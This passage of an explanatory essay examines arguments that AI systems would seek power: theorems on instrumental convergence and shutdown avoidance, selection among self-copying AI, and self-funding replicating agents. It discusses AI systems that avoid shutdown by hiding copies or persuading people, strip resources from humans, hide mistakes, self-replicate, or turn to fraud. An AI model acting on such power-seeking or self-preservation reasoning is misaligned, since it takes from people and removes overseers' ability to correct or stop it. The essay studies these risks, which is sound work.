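A more recent version of the case doesn't depend on people's work staying valuable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes that AI systems should be free to refuse tasks, earn wages, make contracts and own things like land and shares. He contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AI systems still want to hire people to maintain data centres. An AI with no use for human workers might still respect people's property if it relied on the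 same courts to protect its own savings from other AI systems. If one AI seized a pension fund, the others would have reason to worry about their own investments.

But AI systems might agree to take from people and leave each other alone. Salib and Goldstein cite a similar historical case for a different purpose. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated everything they owned. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover loans from anyone the inquisitors imprisoned. The confiscations damaged trust well beyond the victims, as the argument for shared property rights predicts. But the Inquisition kept the money while merchants bore much of the cost, and it went on confiscating.

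## What do the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove?

In each example so far, someone chose a goal for the agent, such as chess wins, paperclips or zinc, and worked out what would follow. Omohundro's claim covers almost every goal, so examples alone can't establish it. Since 2016 several researchers have tried to prove theorems about goals in general. Most of them write about *power* rather than resources. Power here means roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent usually has more of it when it is switched on and has plenty of money or computers.

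The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- *Goal realisation.* Some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

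Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves in one sentence from the claim that some things would help an agent achieve its goals (goal realisation) to the claim that the agent would pursue those things (goal pursuit). Thorstad objects that an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money, in that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he has no wish to rule the world. Fears of an AI takeover depend on a stronger claim, that AI agents would pursue such things to a catastrophic degree (catastrophic goal pursuit). The question for each theorem is therefore which of these three claims it proves.

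### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones, and the resources a region yields go into a common pool that the agent can spend anywhere at the next step. Regions influence each other only through this pool.

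The agent cares about the state in which the universe ends up. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state $s_i$ of each region:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same number whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, one might expect the agent to leave them alone, since it gains nothing directly by changing anything there.

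The result changes when the region contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that yields new resources with no lasting loss. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later replace it. If the agent can spare what the cheap lunch requires, and the yield would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The agent values every state of the region equally, so it loses nothing there by using the cheap lunch, and it does better elsewhere than under any strategy that takes nothing from the region.

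Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the best and worst states of the region differ by 5 units of utility, and using the region's resources elsewhere would gain the agent 8 units, the agent still takes them. If the gain would be only 4 units, the theorem does not establish whether the agent takes them.

A toy version called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, or it can use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Suppose the agent's own region is 000 and the people's region is 101, which is how they want it. Using only its own region, the agent can burn one bit to flip another, which leaves it with a single 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can flip all three of its own and have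 three 1s.

An agent that gives a 1 in the people's region a quarter of the weight it gives a 1 in its own region does the same. If the weight is nine tenths, the agent spares the people's two 1s but still burns their 0 for energy. The people don't get 101 in any of these cases.

The general theorems prove less than this example shows. They prove only that every optimal strategy takes something from the region, which could be one tree from a forest. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region because almost every bit is worth burning and nobody resists. The definition of a cheap lunch also rules out lasting losses to the agent, such as the fines, lost trade and retaliation that held agents back in the economic models.

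Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to leave people alone must show that Earth's resources aren't worth the cost of taking them. They think this would be hard, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in plant and animal matter. This is a reasonable argument about a very powerful AI, but it rests on estimates of costs and benefits that the theorems don't supply. The model also assumes the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it is unsuited to working out when an agent with limited computing power would start taking resources in this way.

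The theorems establish goal pursuit for agents that are indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to a region. Catastrophic goal pursuit depends on whether many AI systems would be that indifferent to the place where people live, which the theorems don't establish.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming what the agent cares about. They fixed the agent's environment and asked what behaviour would be best for each possible goal.

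The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *reward function* $R$ gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy brings the largest total reward after discounting later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

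Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$ onwards if the reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent can no longer affect it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ means an average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

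Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so that is its average reward. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. More options give the agent more power, though each adds less than the one before.

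Turner and colleagues investigated whether optimal agents would choose power by counting the goals that would lead them to do so. Suppose an agent can end up permanently shut down, playing chess, proving theorems or making paperclips. Four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them and another outcome gets it in the other eighteen, so an optimal agent would stay on in three quarters of the cases.

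The general proof takes any reward function under which shutdown is best and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for chess, which makes chess best. Two different functions never become the same function after the swap, so staying on is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as shutdown is. The 2019 paper proves only this lower bound. In the example, the agent has three outcomes to swap with shutdown, so staying on is best in three arrangements for each one in which shutdown is best. Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli later proved a theorem about this kind of ratio.

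The result on shutdown applies to very patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future. An agent that cares only about its next state has no use for options that open up later. Also, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Both actions can lead to two of the same final outcomes, but the one that gives less power reaches them more directly.

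The ability to achieve goals is almost built into this definition of power, since it measures how well an agent can achieve goals on average. The counting argument goes further because it covers what an optimal agent would do, but it supports goal pursuit only if each rearrangement of the rewards is about as plausible as any other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be so, because developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

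### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything difficult. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swapping argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as they are *retargetable*. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

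The video game Pac-Man illustrates the theorem. The player can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. For every setting that makes the agent choose death, there are two others that make it survive, each produced by swapping death with one of the fruits. This holds even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random, for example, survives two times out of three. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost under every setting, because that agent is not retargetable.

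Turner and Tadepalli then considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning method, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so researchers can't retarget it towards the rest of the temple by rewarding different items. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much more thoroughly, can probably reach many more combinations of items. Most of these lie outside the first room, so most rewards would lead it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that this explains why today's harmless systems are weak evidence about future ones, since a system that can't work out how to prevent its own shutdown won't do so under any reward.

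The theorem's prediction depends on which settings one varies. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder, which is one of five possible moves. If the agent chooses by the reward attached to each move, most settings make one of the other four moves best, and the player dies. If it chooses by the reward attached to each outcome, most settings favour climbing down, because that move leads to more outcomes. The theorem shows that a retargetable agent tends to choose from the larger set, but one has to decide separately whether the set contains moves or outcomes.

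However, developers don't pick rewards at random, and we can infer something about the goal an agent learns from its training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only *training-compatible* goals, those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with a training-compatible goal is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

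Suppose a robot learned its job in one building and now works in another. Its training settles how it values the rooms it knew, but a goal that fits that training perfectly can give any values to the new rooms and to the new building's off switch. We can rearrange those values freely, and if there are more ways to stay on than to be off, most arrangements favour staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that Krakovna and Kramar place no further constraints on the learned goal and construct the new situation so that most goals compatible with the training disfavour shutdown. It also notes that they don't settle on one precise version of the claim.

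This improves on counting every conceivable goal, but it still treats all goals that fit the training alike, when training may well favour some of them. A robot that learned to accept the off switch in the old building would probably carry some of that acceptance over to the new building, even though a goal that didn't include accepting the new switch would have led to the same rewards in training.

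In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli report a more basic doubt that Turner has since raised. A capable system may not pursue what its reward function measures, as in the cases of goal misgeneralisation. If so, a count of reward functions isn't a count of the goals that trained systems have. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, while labelling it speculation, that different rewards would still instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, and that the argument could be rebuilt on that basis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are possible, but concedes that Turner's caution applies to these theorems too.

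### Nine harmless states behind the shutdown door

Thorstad disputes the counting itself with an example he calls Dreamland. He imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with a network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If nine such dream states replace the shutdown state of the agent with three ways of staying on, there are twelve final outcomes, and each is the best one in a twelfth of the orderings. Nine of the twelve lie behind the door, so three quarters of the orderings now favour going through it, whereas three quarters favoured staying out before the replacement.

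A defender of the theorems can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers have an easy way to make powerful AI systems harmless, and the danger isn't lasting. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all nine dream states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer but points out that it abandons the theorems' method, because if the number of dream states doesn't matter, neither does the fact that shutdown is only one state.

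The second answer is surely correct for the chess robot, which would stay out because it wins no games in any of the nine states. Omohundro originally argued from a particular goal, such as chess, to what would help achieve it, without counting outcomes. One could try to repair the theorems by assuming that most goals concern the world outside the machine, which is the same however the agent counts its sheep. That is plausible given what people build machines for, but the theorems were meant to hold without assumptions about which goals AI systems are likely to have.

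### Could the agent easily have had another goal?

Thorstad argues that even if the count is right, we can infer little from it about what a particular agent will do. He considers his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, which he values at −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in only a quarter of the possible rearrangements of these numbers, and a crime is best in the rest. He doesn't think luck kept him from becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made most of those rearrangements very unlikely. An AI system that has learned a good deal about morality, even from imperfect training, may be in a similar position.

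This objection is strong against a count over all possible goals but weaker against a count over training-compatible goals, since Krakovna and Kramar ask which goals training leaves open. But someone would still have to show that realistic training leaves open many harmful goals and makes them at all likely.

Thorstad doubts that errors in training would be large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would have an unintended goal but wouldn't endanger anyone. A catastrophe would require a system that gave far too little weight to people's loss of power, or valued something else so much that it could outweigh that loss. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that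 the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the means to carry one out.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about the wrong thing. They predict that agents will avoid shutdown, which matters mainly if an agent is already trying to do something terrible and people want to stop it. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better if it stayed switched on. The theorems apply equally to that agent and to one that wants to rule the world, so they don't show which kind to expect.

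He is right that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over people, but the two may be connected. If people could switch off the whale-saver, it might try to prevent that by hiding a copy, persuading them, or doing something much worse. How far it would go depends on the downsides of each method and on what else it values, and the count includes neither.

### Biases in favour of keeping options open

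"Instrumental Divergence", by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, reaches a milder conclusion. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Gallow finds biases in how agents with unknown desires would choose, including one towards keeping options open, but these biases don't guarantee that an agent will choose that way.

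In a simple example, one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice between two others. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it picks the door with the choice two times out of three. The rest of the time, its favourite is behind the first door, so it gives up the choice without regret. Gallow also argues, as Thorstad reports, that a tendency to preserve options isn't a tendency to make them as likely as possible to remain. An agent may prefer the door with the choice and still see no reason to go to great lengths to protect that choice.

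Gallow also argues that an agent that disempowered humanity might lose options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. This is true of an agent that wants trading partners or good chess opponents, but one that needs nothing from people would lose little and would get rid of those who could restrict its choices. So the bias towards keeping options open doesn't clearly count for or against a takeover. Thorstad concludes more broadly that, without more substantive assumptions about what AI systems want, nobody can show that they will seek power in a troubling sense.

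### What an agent with random goals would choose

Tarsney thinks the sceptics slightly overstate their case. He agrees that the theorems about Markov decision processes rest on rather specific assumptions, such as a goal that adds up rewards step by step, and he looks for a more general result.

He represents the agent's situation as a *decision tree*, a branching diagram in which some forks depend on the agent's choice and others on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent some probability of reaching each outcome. On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of these probabilities.

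The agent maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its utility function. Tarsney expresses this ignorance by letting chance pick the function, subject to three conditions. Exchanging the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, so that no outcome has a head start. No utility function is ruled out in advance. And the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes, since an agent like that would have no goals at all. He then asks how such a *random agent* would choose between two options when one gives it more power, and the answer depends on what "more" means:

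| The more powerful option | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| offers everything the other offers, plus something else | more likely than not to choose it |
| extends what the other offers in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| offers everything the other offers and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| extends what the other offers in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more likely than not to choose it |

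Relabelling means, for example, that a sure way to get apples and a sure way to get pears count as equally powerful. "In every direction" means that the agent could improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. More money or computing power might allow this.

Gallow has warned that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary but argues that they still have consequences. An agent that could extend its options in every direction would accept some risk to do so, however it ranks the outcomes. The proof establishes this only for a small enough risk, which might be one in ten or one in a billion.

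The results also support some of the other drives on Omohundro's list. An agent that survives can do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being destroyed, and it usually has other options too. Free information doesn't take away any of the agent's options either, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous, since the assumption that they help with every possible end is quite idealised.

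But most choices involve giving something up. When the chess robot broke into the second computer, it gave up 1,000 certain wins for a chance of 2,000. Breaking in didn't offer everything that staying on its own computer did, so the strongest results don't apply to that choice.

### Options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options in a way that always predicts which one a random agent would be more likely to take.

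His proof compares two kinds of influence, which are easiest to see with four possible outcomes. With a *veto*, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3. With a *boost*, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, while the other three have 1/6 each. Now take two agents with opposite temperaments:

| | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
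|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent takes the veto because it only needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other takes the boost. Tarsney's three conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either type, so they don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Whichever option a definition of power ranked higher, the resulting prediction would be wrong for one of these populations.

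Knowing that an agent wants power is therefore often not enough to predict what it will do. We would also need to know about the process that gave it its goals, such as whether training tends to produce systems satisfied with most outcomes or with very few. This generalizes the earlier distinction between satiable and unlimited goals.

### When almost total power is within reach

The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes both the veto and the boost, and no expected-utility maximiser can prefer another situation to having it. Real agents will never have absolute power, but power that comes close is nearly as attractive.

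The better an agent is already doing, the less it will risk for near-absolute power, as with the paperclip AI deciding whether to switch on its specialist. Tarsney therefore expects most such agents to find this power worth seeking, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

The theory's predictions depend heavily on the world the AI is in. A superintelligent AI with no serious rivals might have a good chance of gaining absolute power. In a world more like the present one, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to that, and trying to get it is dangerous. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in such a world.

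He doesn't claim that developers will build agents whose goals resemble random ones. Some agents might be averse to seeking power, and could turn down even an option that would increase their power in every respect. But he remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would face severe consequences for failing. Nobody can calculate that without a well-supported view of its likely goals.

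Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If an AI wants different things than people do and won't defer to them, however, it can be sure of getting its way only if they can't prevent it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive in such cases, but he leaves open when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

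## Could competition favour acquisitive, self-copying systems whatever their goals?

The theorems on power-seeking concern what an agent would choose, given its goal. But acquisitive, self-copying systems could also become common without any of them aiming for that. If some systems leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the traits responsible, systems with those traits will eventually outnumber the rest, just as fast-dividing bacteria take over a dish.

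Suppose 1% of AI systems leave 1.1 copies each per generation on average, while the rest leave exactly one. The fast copiers are in the majority after 49 generations and make up 99% of the population after 97.

The argument from competition doesn't assume that systems are economically rational. Omohundro expected self-improvement to make systems more rational, but selection would favour even a system with circular preferences if it spread fast enough. Unlike Omohundro's argument, this one assumes a population of competing systems.

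### What selection requires

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied three conditions for natural selection, which he took from the biologist Richard Lewontin, to AI:

- *Variation.* Individuals differ. AI systems could differ in their goals, their abilities and how strictly their owners restrict them.
- *Inheritance.* New individuals resemble earlier ones. Exact copying meets this condition, but so does modifying an old system, imitating a rival's, or training a new one with the same data and design.
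- *Differential spread.* Some variants spread faster than others, for example because more companies buy them.

Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three easily. He compares it with web browsers, which also evolved without having goals. Chrome took users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.

The conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Browsers, for example, improved because users preferred the better ones. Hendrycks therefore adds a second premise, that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For instance, male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals leave more offspring, so the behaviour persists.

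In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so he expects it to generally do better and spread. That depends on enforcement. If regulators catch one violation in ten and fine the company twenty times what it gained, the law-abiding agent is more profitable.

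Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Such an AI may never acquire a computer or copy itself. Competition could therefore favour selfishness in this sense without favouring the behaviour that Omohundro predicted.

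### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) formally model selection for self-copying. Firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. A machine can produce both goods for people and new machines, and its software determines the split. A machine with the setting $h$ first makes $h$ new machines, if it has enough electricity, and then makes goods. It copies its software onto each new machine. People control the electricity but can't rewrite the software.

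Each machine is used up in production, so it must make one replacement to keep the number of machines constant. An aligned machine has $h = 1$ at the efficient number of machines, and its replacement has the same setting. Neither kind of machine has a goal in Omohundro's sense.

To see what is at stake, suppose that $H$ machines sharing one unit of electricity produce $4H/(1+H)$ units of output. (This formula is an illustration and not from the paper.)

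| Machines | Total output | Used to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine. If a copying error changes the setting to 1.1 on a small fraction of machines, those machines still get the same electricity, so each makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods, and they spread like the fast copiers above. Further errors can produce machines that copy even faster. The process stops at three machines, when each gets only enough electricity to replace itself and people get nothing.

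If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices can keep competition from favouring machines that copy themselves too much. Buyers pay nothing for such machines, so a firm that runs one gives up goods it could have sold and gets worthless machines in return. The firm therefore gives such a machine too little electricity to spread. Ely and Szentes prove that, with suitable prices, the efficient economy is stable.

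Their main theorem concerns buyers who see only a noisy reading of how many machines the seller's machine made. If the reading is even slightly inaccurate, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people get nothing.

The proof is about very small errors in the software. Suppose readings are wrong by at most $a$, so an aligned machine never shows more than $1 + a$. Even if buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading, a machine with the setting $h$ multiplies by

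$$h \times G(1 + a - h)$$

per generation, where $G(1 + a - h)$ is the probability that its reading stays within the normal range.

Suppose readings are wrong by at most 0.1, and large errors are less likely than small ones. The figures here assume that the likelihood falls in a straight line to zero. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is detected 12.5% of the time, so it multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many is detected only 0.5% of the time, so it multiplies by about 1.005 and spreads. Making the excess five times smaller makes detection twenty-five times less likely, so a machine with a small enough excess always spreads.

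The theorem establishes where the economy ends up but not how long that takes. In this example, the machines with 1% too many copies need about 140 generations to double in number. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading error would need about 14,000 generations. Those would take 38 years if each lasted a day, but less than ten days if each lasted a minute, which Hendrycks thinks is possible for AI.

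With slow generations, people would have time to notice that goods were getting scarcer. They could also average many readings to detect a 1% excess that is too small to detect from a single reading. The model excludes this because buyers judge a machine only by the reading from its maker. It also assumes that the largest measurement errors are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% excess one time in twenty, and scrapping the offspring would be enough to make those machines die out.

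The theorem therefore shows that competition between firms won't reliably remove small faults that help an AI system spread, even if every firm can switch its machines off, but it doesn't show that a market in AI systems would starve people.

### People choose which systems to copy

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection among AI systems is more like breeding dogs and cattle for obedience and usefulness than like selection in the wild. Developers and customers choose which systems to keep, and they can choose docile ones, so even a fiercely competitive market needn't favour selfish systems. A trait can also help a species spread without giving it power, as with chickens, which are extremely numerous because people like to eat them.

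The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in a forum post also called *The Selfish Machine*, raises the related objection that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. That is a good reason not to assume that present systems share animals' drives, but Hendrycks's argument is about selection that may happen from now on.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry takes selection more seriously than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But he thinks AI is a long way from reproducing in the wild.

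Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that human breeding of AI can go wrong too. Breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. For example, a system that fails catastrophically in one task in 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without such a failure. They also argue that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and how well people can control it.

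People also select for traits other than obedience. A company that keeps whichever agent earns the most is selecting for profit, and may get an agent that hides its mistakes well. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Systems that become part of a power grid or of someone's personal life are harder to withdraw, so they will tend to last longer even if nobody chose them for that reason.

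Breeders can correct these faults as long as they control which systems get copied. Müller and his co-authors are less confident than Boudry that this control is secure, partly because AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators use measurable criteria to decide when a deployed AI system has become able to evolve.

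### Can an AI system pay for its own copies?

A population that reproduces without human support needs computers, and someone has to pay for them unless the systems steal them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to support itself:

$$\text{expected revenue} \;\ge\; \text{model} + \text{software} + \text{servers} + \text{fees} + \text{retries}$$

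Both sides cover the same period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the AI model, using other software, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed work. An agent that only breaks even can't fund a copy. For the population to persist, agents must also copy themselves faster than people and companies shut them down.

Failed attempts can be the largest cost. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* puts the cheapest step an agent can take at roughly two cents. At that price, each attempt at a 1,000-step job costs $20. An agent that satisfies the client half the time spends $40 per successful job, while one that succeeds one time in forty spends $800.

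The agent Manus succeeded on one in forty projects in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance work such as 3D modelling. Agents have improved since then, so the figure is probably out of date. Running costs have also fallen. Qu and colleagues cite a report that one model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. They also mention a developer's claim that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. If that agent had cost a dollar an hour to run, it would have made a small profit, but its actual costs are unclear, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

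In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an agent's unverified account of its own finances, samiopenlife reports that the agent cost $30 a day to run and earned back about 2% of that. All five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. One platform suspended its account, another rejected every bid it made, and a third had no work for it. Its problem was largely that platforms and customers wouldn't deal with it, and greater ability might not solve that.

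*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent whose descendants number in the thousands after six months, because each generation passes on better tools and strategies. But thousands of agents selling the same service would push its price down. Once the price had fallen to the cost of running an agent, none could afford another copy, so demand for their work would limit their numbers.

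Competition at that point could favour less scrupulous agents. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. An agent that steals its computing power avoids most of the costs in the formula, though the theft also gives people more reason to shut it down.

### Agents built to fund themselves and their copies

Some developers are trying to build such agents. Qu and colleagues describe two partial examples: Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. They note that most projects of this kind depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which makes them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules.

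In 2026 a project called Automaton released code for an agent that has its own wallet and is meant to earn money by working. The agent cuts its spending as its balance falls and counts as "dead" at zero, according to the Hong Kong Commercial Daily. A successful agent pays for a child and gives it starting money, and the child must then support itself. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* notes that each child inherits a set of rules, including one against doing harm, but argues that such rules do not make an agent aligned.

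The README of *Automaton* describes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence and replicate, but includes no earnings figures. The project shows that someone wants to create the conditions for selection, but it doesn't show that an agent can survive in them.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports simulations in which agents that needed energy to keep running produced, traded and negotiated over resources without any economic instructions. This suggests that needing resources to keep running can lead to acquisitive behaviour, although the simulations had scarcity and opportunities to trade built in.

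The most detailed results come from a much simpler system. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes servers that share videos, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and follow fixed rules without a language model. Every twelve hours, each server checks its funds and pays for a child server if it would still have enough left for about 81 to 114 days. The threshold depends on a number called *caution*, which each child inherits with a slight change, so the design includes both inheritance and variation.

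Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the servers' code on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market. In the first run, the original server started with €10,000 and there was no income. The number of its descendants grew to 33, but all were dead by day 153. In a second run, they set income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half the payments. The population mostly stayed between 40 and 80 for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. In the real world, each server would have to earn €3.27 a day to break even. Its customers would pay about ten times the usual price for storage, so they would have to be people who couldn't keep their files online elsewhere.

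While income was flowing, the less cautious servers had about 50% more children. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected the cautious servers to survive better when income stopped, but found that they died slightly more often, and concluded that selection favoured low caution. The population figures support this less clearly. On day 450, the most cautious group made up about 43% of living servers and the least cautious about 40%, while the group in between had shrunk. The pauses in income were also short, and a long one might have ruined the servers that spent their savings on children.

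## Are real AI systems well described as economic agents?

Selection could favour the self-funding servers even though they followed fixed rules and had no goals. But Omohundro mostly predicts what a system will do from its goals, and those predictions apply to real AI systems only if the systems choose roughly as an economically rational agent would.

### Why engineers might build *homo economicus*

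*Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, is a poor model of people. But *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic version, called *machina economicus*.

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the rational economic agent economists' "Mythical Agent" and argues that AI systems can come closer to it than people can. Both have limited information and computing power, but people also have cognitive biases, which an AI system could unlearn. He adds that AI developers already use functions similar to utility functions. An image classifier, for example, learns by minimising its expected number of wrong labels. But this describes how developers train the classifier, and a trained system need not have its training objective as a goal.

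Customers give developers another reason to aim for rationality. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from the rocket against the $100,000 cost of intercepting it.

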